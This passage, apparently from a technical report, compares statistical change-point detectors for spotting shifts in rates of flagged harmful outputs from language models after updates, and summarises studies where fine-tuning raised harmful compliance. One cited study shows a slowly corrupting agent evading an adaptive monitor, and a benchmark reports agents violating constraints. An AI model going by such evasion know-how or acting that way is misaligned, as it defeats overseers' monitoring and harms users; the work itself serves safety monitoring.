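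For strong signals, the exact penalty may hardly matter. Scargle and colleagues took photon records from 532 gamma-ray bursts, ran the method on random samples an eighth of the size, and compared the resulting blocks with a histogram of all the photons. The average error stayed roughly the same over a broad range of penalties. Flag records have much weaker signals, so the choice of penalty can determine whether the method reports any change.

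### Whether the formula gives the promised false-alarm rate

The documentation for *Events*, the fitness function that the Python library Astropy applies to event data, warns that $p_0$, the nominal false alarm probability, "does not seem to be an accurate representation of the actual false alarm probability." It doesn't say whether the actual rate is higher or lower. For anyone who wants to trigger an alarm, it recommends running trials on signal-free noise and using the results to choose the penalty. The default is still $p_0 = 0.05$, so a user who keeps it may not get a 5% false alarm rate.

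One recalibration gave nearly the same penalty as the event formula. *Study of the X-ray activity of Sgr A\** (2014) used about 4,000 photons from the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. It rejected the published relation because that relation rested on Gaussian noise and at most 1,024 data points, though these objections apply better to the original paper's calibration for Gaussian measurements than to its event formula. New simulations gave a penalty of 7.01 for a false-alarm probability of 3%, compared with 7.17 from the event formula. But the new value came from only 100 simulated records, so a 3% rate amounts to three false alarms.

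*Multi-scale time- and frequency-domain likelihood analysis with photon weights* (Kerr, 2019) reports a much higher false-alarm rate. Kerr redistributed gamma-ray photons at random among time cells and found about $0.8\,e^{-0.8 \times \text{penalty}}$ spurious blocks per cell. At a penalty of 8, which he recommends for many analyses, that is about 0.0013 per cell, or 1.3 false blocks in a record of 1,000 cells. The formula of Scargle and colleagues puts the chance of any false alarm in such a record at 0.7%. Kerr weighted each photon by how likely it was to come from the source and used fixed stretches of time as cells, so the two simulations did not test the same thing. Still, the results differ by a factor of about 200, which is a good reason not to reuse a penalty chosen for other data.

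*Threshold for Extended Emission in Short Gamma-Ray Bursts* (2009) reports that longer series need a lower penalty, but in the later simulations they needed a higher one. The later result is more plausible because a longer series has more places where noise can produce a false change point.

A company could calibrate the penalty on its own log with fairly little effort. The simplest way is to scatter the same number of flags at random among the checked outputs, run the method on the result, and repeat both steps a few thousand times. *X-ray Activity of the RS CVn-type Star σ Gem* (2026) did much the same with X-ray photons. It removed the gaps in observation, spread the observed number of events uniformly at random over the remaining time, and put each of 5,000 simulated series through the same binning and background subtraction as the real data. A penalty of 8.31 gave a 1% false-alarm rate.

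A penalty calibrated this way should depend on the number of flags, not the flag rate. *No sign of G2's encounter affecting Sgr A\*'s X-ray flaring rate* (2019) explains that a different count rate changes only the height of the blocks, not the chance of a false boundary. One table of penalties by number of flags could therefore serve for both harassment and self-harm, provided both are rare.

Simulating more records gives a more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. With a target of 5%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 records and about 2.2 for 100. Analysts also count false alarms differently. The σ Gem study counted a series once if it had any false boundaries. *Exploring IceCube Neutrino Alerts with the HAWC Observatory* (2025) counted every false boundary, so a record with three counted three times. In both cases the software's output included the two ends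 of the record, which the analyst has to leave out of the count.

### Weak signals

Calibration on pure noise can't measure missed changes, so Scargle and colleagues simulated records containing a change. They compared the results with a theoretical limit derived by Arias-Castro, Donoho and Huo. For $N$ measurements with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit is an amplitude of $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. As $N$ grows, Arias-Castro and colleagues' test reliably detects a raised stretch above that amplitude and has no power below it.

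In the simplest demonstration, each record had 100 measurements, and the middle half was higher than the rest. The method missed this raised block when its height was 0.2 or 0.32 times the limit. It found the block at 0.5 and 1.0 times the limit and placed its edges with small errors. Scargle and colleagues then averaged results over many records of 32 to 2,048 measurements, scoring each result on the number of boundaries and their positions. The errors became small at heights around the limit or somewhat below it, so they conclude that the method is close to the best possible.

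That conclusion looks too favorable for long blocks. The theoretical test multiplies the data by a template of the raised block and adds up the products, so a long block should be detectable at a lower height than a short one. With the template scaled in the usual way, 50 measurements raised by 0.32 of the limit, or about $0.97\sigma$ each, give a total signal of about $6.9\sigma$. Even if half the record must serve as the baseline, the signal is about $4.9\sigma$, well above the limit of $3.0\sigma$, yet the method missed this block. Scargle and colleagues also ran a version with a limit that falls as the block gets longer, but they multiplied it by an arbitrary factor of 8 for plotting. The simulations also used Gaussian measurements and a different fitness function, so they give no detection rate for flags.

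The 2009 study of gamma-ray bursts counted missed and false blocks together. In 10,000 simulated series with four true blocks, a penalty of 7.5 led to false blocks in about 1% of the series and no missed blocks. The true blocks must have been easy to detect, since no penalty can rule out misses when the change is small.

### How many flags a change needs

The fitness formula gives a fair estimate of how long it takes to detect a change. Suppose the record before an update is very long, so that the old rate is well known, and the update multiplies the rate by $r$. Let $n$ be the number of flags expected at the old rate from the outputs since the update. The actual number is about $rn$.

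Putting the new outputs in their own block raises the fitness by $rn \ln r$, because each of the $rn$ new flags now has a rate $r$ times higher than before. Against that, the new outputs no longer pull up the average of the long old block, and the correction for this comes to $-(r-1)n$. The expected gain is therefore

$$n\,(r \ln r - r + 1),$$

and it reaches the penalty when

$$n = \frac{\text{penalty}}{r \ln r - r + 1}.$$

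The table uses a penalty of 6, which the formula gives for 1,000 flags and a 5% false-alarm probability. The two rates come from the ChatGPT figures of Williams and colleagues. The rate of flagged harassment under GPT-5 is 32 per 100,000, and the rate of flagged self-harm under GPT-5.2 is 5 per 100,000.

| Change in rate | Flags expected at the old rate | Outputs needed at 32 per 100,000 | Outputs needed at 5 per 100,000 |
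|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 10% | 1,240 | 3.9 million | 25 million |
| Rise of 25% | 207 | 650,000 | 4.1 million |
| Rise of 50% | 55 | 173,000 | 1.1 million |
| Doubling | 16 | 49,000 | 310,000 |
| Tripling | 5 | 14,000 | 93,000 |
| Halving | 39 | 122,000 | 780,000 |

For small changes, the number of flags needed for detection is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the change, so a 10% rise takes about 80 times as long to detect as a doubling. A halving takes two and a half times as long to detect as a doubling because flags arrive more slowly after the rate falls. This extra delay matters less when the main concern is a model getting worse.

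A service that checks 50,000 outputs a day would detect a doubling of harassment in about a day and a doubling of self-harm in about six days. If it updates its model every month, it checks 1.5 million outputs between updates, which is enough to detect a 25% rise in harassment or a 50% rise in self-harm. A 10% rise in either would probably still be undetected when the next update changed the rate again.

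The real shifts between GPT-5 versions fall on both sides of this line. Flagged harassment rose by a factor of 2.2 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, a change that takes about 35,000 outputs to detect by the same formula. It then fell by a fifth from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, which takes about 380,000 outputs to detect.

The table gives the points at which the *expected* gain reaches the penalty, but the actual number of flags will be lower than expected about half the time. For a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, $n$ has to be about 31 instead of 16, and the other rows also need roughly twice the exposure. A short baseline further increases the exposure needed. In the earlier example with 200 flags before the update, the gain exceeded the penalty after about 353,000 outputs, whereas an unlimited baseline would have needed about 250,000 at the same penalty. A longer baseline raises the penalty slightly,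 but going from 1,000 flags to 10,000 increases the values in the table by only 18%.

### Raising an alarm while outputs arrive

All these delays assume that somebody is running the method when the gain crosses the penalty. The method can run while flags arrive, and in trigger mode it stops at the first boundary. This appeals to astronomers because they don't need to decide in advance how long a burst might last. A conventional trigger compares the event rate in a fixed-length window with a threshold, so many lengths have to be tried. The burst detector on the Swift satellite uses about 800 criteria.

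Checking after every flag produces more false alarms than a single check at the end. *The IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (Aartsen, Ackermann and colleagues, 2017) shows why with a small invented data set. As the method took in new points, it added a boundary at one step and removed it at the next. An analyst who looked only at the finished record would never have seen that boundary, but an alarm would already have sounded. The 5% in the formula applies to a single check of one record, so the chance of at least one false alarm over repeated checks is higher.

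Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm by an amount that depends on how much their data overlap. Two checks one flag apart use almost the same data and will usually agree. But separate stretches of data are nearly independent, so if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 stretches is about 64%. With a fixed penalty and an endless record, a false alarm will eventually occur. It therefore makes more sense to state a trigger's false-alarm rate per week or per month than per record, and to estimate it by simulating the whole procedure, including the repeated checks.

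An operator can hold back the alarm until the boundary has stayed in the same place for a set time, an option Scargle and colleagues mention. This would filter out some of the boundaries that come and go, but it would lengthen the delay. Alternatively, an operator can accept more false alarms to gain sensitivity. Aartsen and colleagues simulated supernovae at various distances from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, with 1,000 data sets for each distance. Allowing more false alarms let the detector find supernovae farther away.

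The computing time grows with the square of the number of flags, so a trigger that never discards old data eventually becomes too slow. Scargle and colleagues suggest a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent part of the record. The window also stops slow drifts in the background from building up into a false boundary.

But a short window soon drops the flags that show the old rate. If the window holds the latest 50 flags and the rate doubles, the expected gain peaks at 3.0, below the penalty of 4.6, when about 28 of the flags come from after the change. The gain then falls as more old flags drop out, so the method will usually miss the doubling. For the expected gain to reach the penalty, the window must hold about 80 flags for a doubling and about 260 for a 50% rise. If the old rate is GPT-5's rate for harassment, 260 flags correspond to about 800,000 outputs at that rate.

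### The JUNO trigger

The Jiangmen Underground Neutrino Observatory (JUNO), a 20,000-tonne detector in southern China, uses Bayesian blocks to detect exploding stars in real time. *A Low-energy Threshold and Multi-messenger Trigger System for the JUNO Experiment* describes how the physicists first remove most of the background. Particles in the right energy range arrive at a rate of about 0.8 a second, and most are muons from cosmic rays. Discarding everything close in time to a muon reduces this to 0.03 a second. Requiring the delayed second flash that an antineutrino produces leaves about 64 candidates a day.

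The programme runs Bayesian blocks on the latest 50 candidates, which cover about 19 hours at the background rate. This window suits a supernova in our galaxy, which would produce thousands of neutrinos in about ten seconds, but it would be too short for most changes in a language model. An alarm requires at least two blocks and a rising rate. The programme then calculates twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the many-block and one-block descriptions, and adds a smaller score based on the number of low-energy events in a 5-millisecond window.

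The total has to exceed 35 to limit false alerts to one a week, or 42 to limit them to one a month. Nearly all of the score in background data comes from Bayesian blocks, so these thresholds correspond to gains of roughly 17.5 and 21, far above the penalties of 5 to 8 discussed so far. If background events were independent, the formula would put the odds of a gain of 17.5 at about one in ten million per look, although this is well beyond the range in which anyone has tested it. The thresholds have to be so high because real background events sometimes come in clusters.

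JUNO had a false alert of this kind in March 2026. A very energetic muon disturbed the detector for longer than the 1.5 milliseconds that the programme discards after each muon. About a tenth of a second later, four candidates arrived almost together. Bayesian blocks correctly detected that the rate had jumped, and the total score was 58. The physicists plan to discard more data after the most energetic muons.

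The physicists set the thresholds by running the trigger over a month of real data from 2025. Two earlier JUNO monitors, whose thresholds came from simulated background, had a 50% chance of detecting a supernova about 350 kiloparsecs (1.1 million light-years) away. The new monitor has the same chance at 220 to 280 kiloparsecs, depending on the type of star. The physicists attribute the difference mainly to backgrounds that the simulations left out, such as light sensors that occasionally flash by themselves. Because the signal weakens with the square of the distance, a burst now has to be 1.6 to 2.5 times as strong to have a 50% chance of detection. The old range was arguably too high, because the simulated data were cleaner than the detector's real data.

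*Detecting Neutrinos from Supernova Bursts in PandaX-4T* (2024) checked its chosen false-alarm rate by running the detector's trigger on calibration and commissioning data, and found about as many false alerts as expected. A company could do the same with flags from a period without updates, though it may not have enough flags. JUNO's threshold for one false alert a month rests on a single month of data, in which one alert more or less would make a large difference. A service that changes its model every few weeks may never have a full month without an update, and would have to combine data from the stretches between updates.

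## Other detectors: known dates, control charts and betting tests

A developer who knows when an update went live can test for a shift at that date, which is more sensitive than Bayesian blocks for a single update. Other methods are better suited to raising an alarm while outputs arrive. The published comparisons mostly use other kinds of data, so the figures for flags below are calculations based on the earlier example, in which an update after output 1,000,000 raises the rate from 2 to 3 flags per 10,000.

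### Testing a known date

Bayesian blocks still detects no change after 250,000 outputs from the new model. By then, the new model has produced a fifth of the outputs on record and 75 of the 275 flags. The known-date test compares that count with the 55 flags expected if the rate had stayed the same, when each flag would have had a one-in-five chance of coming after the update. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{275 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}$, or about 6.6, so 75 is three standard deviations above the expected number. The exact binomial probability of 75 or more flags is 0.0022, about 1 in 450. Allowing for an equally surprising fall raises it to about 0.004.

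Both methods use the same flags and differ only in how large a gain they require. At a date fixed in advance, a gain of 1.92 gives a 5% false-alarm probability. The search requires 5.38, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.001 at any single position, about as strict as dividing the 5% among 50 dates. In the example, the gain passes 1.92 about 99,000 outputs after the update and exceeds the penalty after about 353,000. At 50,000 outputs a day, the search detects the change about five days later than the fixed-date test.

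The difference matters most for small shifts. With a known date and a long baseline, detecting a 10% rise in harassment takes about 1.2 million outputs instead of 3.9 million. The smaller sample can be collected between monthly updates, though random variation would still hide the rise about half the time.

The lower threshold is valid only if the date is chosen before seeing the flags and tested only once. A company that tests twelve updates a year could divide the 5% by twelve, which raises the required gain at each date to about 4.1, still less than the penalty.

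### What the search still adds

The search covers updates that nobody announced or recorded, and it can also find delayed effects. If users take a week to discover that a new model will write something the old one refused, a comparison split at the release date puts a week of normal outputs in the "after" group.

The search also checks whether the rate changed at the update. Suppose the rate rose from 2 to 3 per 10,000 at output 800,000, four days before the update, for an unrelated reason. By output 1,500,000 there would be 220 flags before the update and 150 after it. The known-date test would compare those 150 with an expected 123, again a difference of about three standard deviations, and the developer would probably blame the update. Bayesian blocks would put the boundary at output 800,000, where the gain is 7.55, compared with 4.19 at the update. The likelihood is therefore about 29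 times higher with the boundary at the earlier position.

A developer can therefore use the known-date test to decide whether the rate differs before and after the update, and Bayesian blocks to estimate when the change happened.

### Running both versions at once

Comparing flagged-output rates before and after an update also means comparing different weeks. A company can avoid this by serving the old and new versions at the same time and assigning users to them at random, so that a news event or a school holiday affects both groups alike. Assigning users is better than assigning individual outputs because it keeps each conversation with one model.

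This design needs more new traffic because it can't use the million old outputs already in the log. For the expected difference between rates of 2 and 3 flags per 10,000 to equal three standard deviations, each version needs about 450,000 outputs, or 900,000 in total. That takes 18 days at 50,000 outputs a day, compared with five for the known-date test. I would be inclined to accept the longer wait when a decision to withdraw a model depends on the result.

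The old version also has to stay available, which an outside auditor can't arrange.

The comparison can run while outputs arrive. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes a sequential test for two parallel streams that have the same distribution until one of them changes. But a second stream is often missing. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that has just deployed an AI scribe and has little earlier data of any kind.

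A cheaper variant sends the same stored requests to both versions. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose reporting the share of requests on which consecutive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering or abstaining:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right].$$

They note that this statistic misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. Using "flagged" and "not flagged" as the outcomes would partly fix that, but $D$ counts gained and lost flags alike. It is 0.06% if 40 requests in 100,000 gain a flag and 20 lose one, which raises the flag rate, and also if 30 gain a flag and 30 lose one, which leaves the rate unchanged. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment.

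### Cumulative-sum charts

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running score of the evidence for a specified new rate $p_1$ over the old rate $p_0$:

$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ln\frac{P(x_n \mid p_1)}{P(x_n \mid p_0)}\right).$$

The operator raises an alarm when the score $S_n$ reaches a threshold. If the old rate is 2 flags per 10,000 outputs and the new rate is 3, each flag adds 0.405 and each clean output subtracts 0.0001. Over 10,000 outputs, these changes add up to an average of −0.19 at the old rate and +0.22 at the new one. Resetting negative scores to zero stops a long quiet period from delaying a later alarm.

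Designers of such charts measure false alarms by the average run length, the mean number of outputs before an alarm when nothing has changed. As Shin and colleagues explain, if both rates are known, no other method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay. For an average run length of 30 million outputs, or 20 months at 1.5 million a month, the threshold in the example is about 6.2 and the average delay is about 248,000 outputs. Bayesian blocks would need almost the same number of outputs with an unlimited baseline. But the chart's average run length already accounts for a check after every output, while the 5% false-alarm rate for Bayesian blocks covers only a single check.

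The chart's weakness is that someone has to specify both the old rate and the new one. If it is designed for a 50% rise, its statistic falls on average unless the true rise exceeds 23%, so it can barely detect a 10% rise. An error in the old rate is worse. An estimate from 200 flags has a standard error of about 7%, and if the true old rate is 7% higher than the estimate, the average run length drops from 30 million outputs to about 8 million, or one false alarm every five months.

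### Bayesian online detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid choosing a new rate. Their method tracks the run length $r_t$, the number of outputs since the last change, and assigns a probability to every possible value. With each new output $x_t$, a run either continues or ends:

$$P(r_t = r+1,\, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1}=r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_r\,(1-H),$$

$$P(r_t = 0,\, x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1}=r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_r\,H.$$

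Here $\pi_r$ is the probability of the new output given the data in that run, and the hazard $H$ is the prior chance of a change at each step. With the gamma prior from the theory section, the probability that the next output is flagged is about $(N+\alpha)/(T+\beta)$ for a run of $T$ outputs with $N$ flags. Dividing the value for each run length by the sum over all run lengths gives the probability of that run length.

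One of Adams and MacKay's demonstrations closely resembles a flag record. They modelled British coal-mine explosions from 1851 to 1962 that killed ten or more men as a Poisson process, with a prior average of 1,000 weeks between rate changes. Their plot marks the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887, but they report no probability that the rate changed at that date.

If the priors are right, the method gives exact probabilities, which Bayesian blocks does not. These probabilities can depend heavily on the hazard, though. In the example, the evidence for a change somewhere was about 7 to 1 at 500,000 outputs after the update. Ignoring histories with several changes, the probability of a change is then about 88% with a hazard of one change per 1.5 million outputs, but about 41% with one per 15 million. With a constant hazard, $P(r_t=0)$ always equals $H$, so the alarm has to use the total probability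 of recent changes instead.

None of this limits false alarms to a stated rate. *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023) notes that earlier work on the method seldom analysed false alarms or delay. It uses a restarted version with guarantees on both for yes-or-no data. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends the delay bound to data with more than two categories.

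### Betting tests

A betting test treats evidence as money. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each output at odds that would be fair under the old rate. With $x_i = 1$ for a flag and 0 otherwise, the gambler's wealth is

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1+\lambda\left(\frac{x_i}{p_0}-1\right)\right].$$

With $p_0$ at 2 per 10,000 and a stake $\lambda$ of 0.0001, a flag multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a clean output multiplies it by 0.9999. If the rate hasn't risen, the gambler can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality turns this into a guarantee:

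$$P\left(W_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha.$$

If the operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 dollars, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the operator checks. If the betting starts at the update and the rate rises to 3 per 10,000, the expected logarithm of the wealth reaches $\ln 20$ after about 138,000 outputs. The known-date test needs 99,000, but the operator can check the result only once. Richter and colleagues' toxicity audit also uses a betting test.

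When the date is unknown, the gambler can receive a new dollar at every output and bet it from then on. Shin and colleagues call the resulting process an e-detector. With $L_n$ for the factor in square brackets, the total wealth is

$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1}+1).$$

If nothing has changed, the expected total can't exceed the number of dollars put in, which is the number of outputs so far. An alarm set at $1/\alpha$ dollars therefore takes at least $1/\alpha$ outputs on average to go off. For an average run length of at least 30 million outputs, the delay in the example is roughly 280,000 outputs. Tracking only the most successful dollar, as CUSUM does, would take about 750,000 with the same threshold. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend using the sum when there is no way to calculate an exact threshold.

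The guarantee holds even if the old rate varies, as long as the chance of a flag, given everything seen so far, never exceeds $p_0$. Repeated forbidden requests from one user break that condition too. The operator can raise $p_0$ to allow for them, but then smaller rises go undetected. If the new rate is unknown, the gambler can divide each dollar among ten different stakes. In the example, this delays detection by at most about 106,000 outputs compared with using the best stake alone.

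| Method | Supplied in advance | False-alarm standard | Outputs needed after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-date test | Date | 5%, one look | 99,000 |
| Bayesian blocks | Neither date nor rates | Nominal 5%, one look | 353,000 |
| Betting test from the update | Date, old rate, stake | At most 5%, unlimited looks | 138,000 |
| CUSUM | Old and new rates | One per 30 million outputs | 248,000 |
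| E-detector, sum | Old rate, stake | At most one per 30 million outputs | 280,000 |

The known-date test and Bayesian blocks estimate the old rate from the record and look for changes in either direction. The other three use the true old rate and look only for rises, so their figures somewhat overstate their relative performance.

### Comparisons on yes-or-no data and counts

Shin and colleagues simulated yes-or-no data whose rate rose from 50% to 60%, with a target average run length of 500 and 5,000 repetitions. CUSUM with the correct new rate had a worst average delay of 91.3 observations. A generalized likelihood-ratio test, which tries every starting point and fits the best new rate to each, had a delay of 123.7, which is 35% longer. Of the methods compared, this test is the most similar to Bayesian blocks. The e-detector based on the sum performed well despite its cautious threshold.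 The simulated rates are over a thousand times higher than those for harassment, so the ranking may not hold for harassment.

The same authors tried e-detectors on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. Applied to the points margin in each game, the sum raised an alarm in March 2015, during LeBron James's first season back with the team. The maximum, with the same threshold, did not raise one until February 2016.

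Astronomers have compared detectors on counts of rare events. Dilillo, Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Gamma-ray burst detection with Poisson-FOCuS and other trigger algorithms*, score an interval with $x$ photons, where the background predicts $b$, as

$$S=\sqrt{2\left[x\ln(x/b)-(x-b)\right]}.$$

With an unlimited baseline, Bayesian blocks would calculate a gain of $S^2/2$, so a threshold of five standard deviations corresponds to a gain of 12.5. The hard part is choosing which intervals to test. Of the 491 bursts that triggered the Fermi satellite's monitor in its first two years, at least 83 triggered it on timescales that an older instrument's algorithm never tested. A company that compares only daily and weekly flag totals can likewise miss shifts that show up on other timescales.

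*Poisson-FOCuS* (Ward, Dilillo and colleagues, 2022) introduced an algorithm of the same name that effectively tests every interval ending at the present. Dilillo and colleagues found that the algorithm matched a brute-force search supplied with the true background, except when its own background estimate limited its performance. On three weeks of real data, it found every burst that Fermi had detected, plus extra events that probably came from the Sun. Dilillo and colleagues considered Bayesian blocks too slow for small satellites.

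*Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) introduces PELT, a faster method for analysing a finished record. PELT adds a pruning rule to the dynamic programme of Jackson and colleagues, permanently discarding a possible last change-point once a later one is certain to do at least as well. With the same fitness and penalty, it finds the same optimum. Its expected running time grows in proportion to the record's length only if changes keep occurring as the record lengthens. Otherwise, it can still grow with the square of the length. The saving is irrelevant for 350 flags, but PELT becomes attractive for 100,000, where the unpruned programme would evaluate about five billion candidate blocks.

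### Proposals for language models in 2026

Xie's position piece describes the general approach, in which an operator reduces each interaction to a score, such as whether a flagger marked it, and raises an alarm when a statistic built from the scores crosses a threshold. Xie adds that the operator should act on an alarm, which may mean suspending a feature, calling in human reviewers or discarding calibration from before the change.

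*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares a fixed baseline with one that is regularly updated. In its simulation, five agents built on GPT-4o mini exchanged answers to 50 questions, and the correct answers to some questions changed over time. A chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. An adaptive chart, which recalculated its baseline from the latest 200 steps, avoided most of these, but after 200 steps a lasting shift had become part of the baseline. When one agent gradually began giving corrupted replies over 800 steps, the adaptive chart largely missed it. In 100 repeat simulations that used a lightweight substitute for the language model, the slow attack was almost indistinguishable from no attack when the strictest threshold was used.

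A series of small updates could have the same effect. Twelve monthly updates that each increase the flagged-output rate by 5% would increase it by about 80% in a year, but a chart that resets its baseline every month might never raise an alarm. Bayesian blocks run on the whole year's data would still include the early flags for comparison.

Betting monitors have had more direct tests on models. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) monitored the miss rate of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions. Every harmful change triggered an alarm within 5,000 queries, and no harmless run did. In a test that continued across a swap, the monitor detected 88–89% of the harmful drifts. The misses occurred at rates of several per cent, which makes them far easier to track than most harmful outputs.

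Zhou and colleagues came closest to monitoring a real update. Their monitor learns what to bet on, either from numerical representations of text or from yes-or-no questions that a language model proposes. They tested it first on artificial shifts, such as restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, and then on clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the change faster than monitors with a fixed measure. The questions also helped to explain the change. After the update, clinicians less often had to restructure notes or delete unnecessary material.

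That experiment detected a change in the text of drafts and edits, a much broader target than a harmful-output rate. Zhou and colleagues estimated normal behaviour from only 30 earlier examples and found that this controlled false alarms well in their tests. At 32 harassment flags per 100,000 outputs, a sample of 30 would have about a 1% chance of containing a flag, so a monitor of flagged outputs would need a calibration set thousands of times larger.

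## Controlled experiments: what an update moves, the outputs or the flagger

An experimenter can hold the prompts fixed and change only the model, so different user requests can't explain a shift in flags. Some updates tested this way multiplied a model's harmful outputs, and others multiplied a flagger's false positives on the same harmless prompts. Bayesian blocks would place a boundary at the update in both cases.

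### The same prompts through two models

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B-Instruct, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B-Instruct v0.2. They did this by fine-tuning each one on 50,000 instructions with unsafe answers, and saved ten checkpoints (copies of the model at successive points in the training). The original and each checkpoint then continued the same text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, gave every continuation a score between 0 and 1, roughly the share of readers who would find it toxic.

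Their test is a betting test of the kind described in the previous section, except that a small neural network $\phi$ places the bets. After each batch of prompts, the network trains on all the scores so far and learns to tell the two models apart. On the next batch of $b$ prompts, the gambler's wealth grows or shrinks by the factor

$$S_t = \prod_{i=1}^{b} \frac{1+\phi(B_i)-\phi(B'_i)}{e^{\epsilon}},$$

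where $B_i$ is the original model's score on prompt $i$ and $B'_i$ is the altered model's score on the same prompt. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is zero if any change matters. The alarm again sounds at 20 times the starting wealth, for a false-alarm limit of 5%.

The betting test ran 48 times on each checkpoint, with up to 2,000 prompts per run. It detected even the checkpoints closest to the original Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and it needed only hundreds of prompts for the more heavily altered ones. When each original model was compared with itself under different random seeds, in 24 runs per model, the betting test's highest false alarm rate was 4.2%. A standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every batch, had a rate of 8.3% for two of the three models. That difference is one false alarm versus two in 24 runs, so the betting test's mathematical guarantee is a much better reason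 to prefer it than this comparison.

The test needs so few prompts because every continuation contributes a graded score. A company that stores the flagger's scores as well as its flags could therefore learn far more from a small sample.

In a second experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on unrelated tasks such as mathematics, translation and describing code. They made five versions, each trained on three randomly chosen kinds of task, and the tuning raised average toxicity. The most toxic version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a Llama 3 model deliberately trained to refuse less. The test detected all five versions in every run when its tolerance was set to the difference caused by changing the original model's sampling settings.

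A loose tolerance can hide a large change, though. In a comparison of translations from two bigger models, one averaged about 55% higher than the other on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations (0.123 against 0.079). The test reported no difference in ten runs because the tolerance was set to the improvement from adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which was nearly as large as the gap between the models.

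Random noise in the toxicity scores slowed detection but did not lower the final detection rate. A consistent bias in the scores does no harm if it affects both models in the same way, but an update can make it affect them differently.

### How far updates move harmful outputs

Much larger shifts have come from fine-tuning on ordinary data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models. Three of the five training datasets contain general instructions with answers (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), and the other two contain school mathematics and medical exam questions. Every version received the same 288 harmful requests, and a judging model counted the responses that complied.

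Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions, nearly all of them trained on the general instructions. Training on the mathematics or medical data mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on the mathematics problems. Results also differed by up to 26 points across three runs with the same model and data but different random seeds. A developer therefore can't predict the shift from the training data alone.

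*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports smaller shifts in a Qwen model. The original model refused 87.1% of harmful requests, a version fine-tuned on harmless data refused 78.6%, and a version fine-tuned on harmful data refused 62.3%. The set of requests was small, and the drop to 78.6% is within the noise.

New versions from the original developer can move the rate either way. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that attacks produced harmful content 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. An automated search evolved attacks against each model separately, so the prompts differed between models. The table gives these results as rate ratios, which determine how quickly Bayesian blocks can detect a shift. Of Cao and colleagues' models, it includes only the fine-tunes that raised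 compliance by at least 10 points.

| Change to the model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 49–85 |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 7.5–11 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ordinary fine-tuning | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% | 2.5–3.2 |
| Ministral 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 1.9–3.8 |
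| Qwen, fine-tuning on harmless data | 12.9% | 21.4% | 1.7 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning on harmful data | 12.9% | 37.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 | 19.0% | 33.7% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 | 33.7% | 12.3% | 0.36 |

The largest ratios are the least certain. Before fine-tuning, Llama gave compliant answers to 2 of 288 requests (0.7%), so one more would have cut its ratios by a third. The change itself is not in doubt, because a rise from 2 compliant answers to 98 has a gain of 69 under the either-or formula, against a penalty of about 5.

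Other comparisons of successive releases show no consistent direction of change. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misbehaviour became less frequent in five families and more frequent in four. Each scenario counts for 2.5 percentage points, and the paper bases its claim of worsening on the Grok and GPT families alone. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that harmful responses rose by 8% overall between two generations of GPT models, but this combines an 18% rise on prompts with images and a 4% fall on text-only prompts. A service whose users rarely send images might have seen its rate fall.

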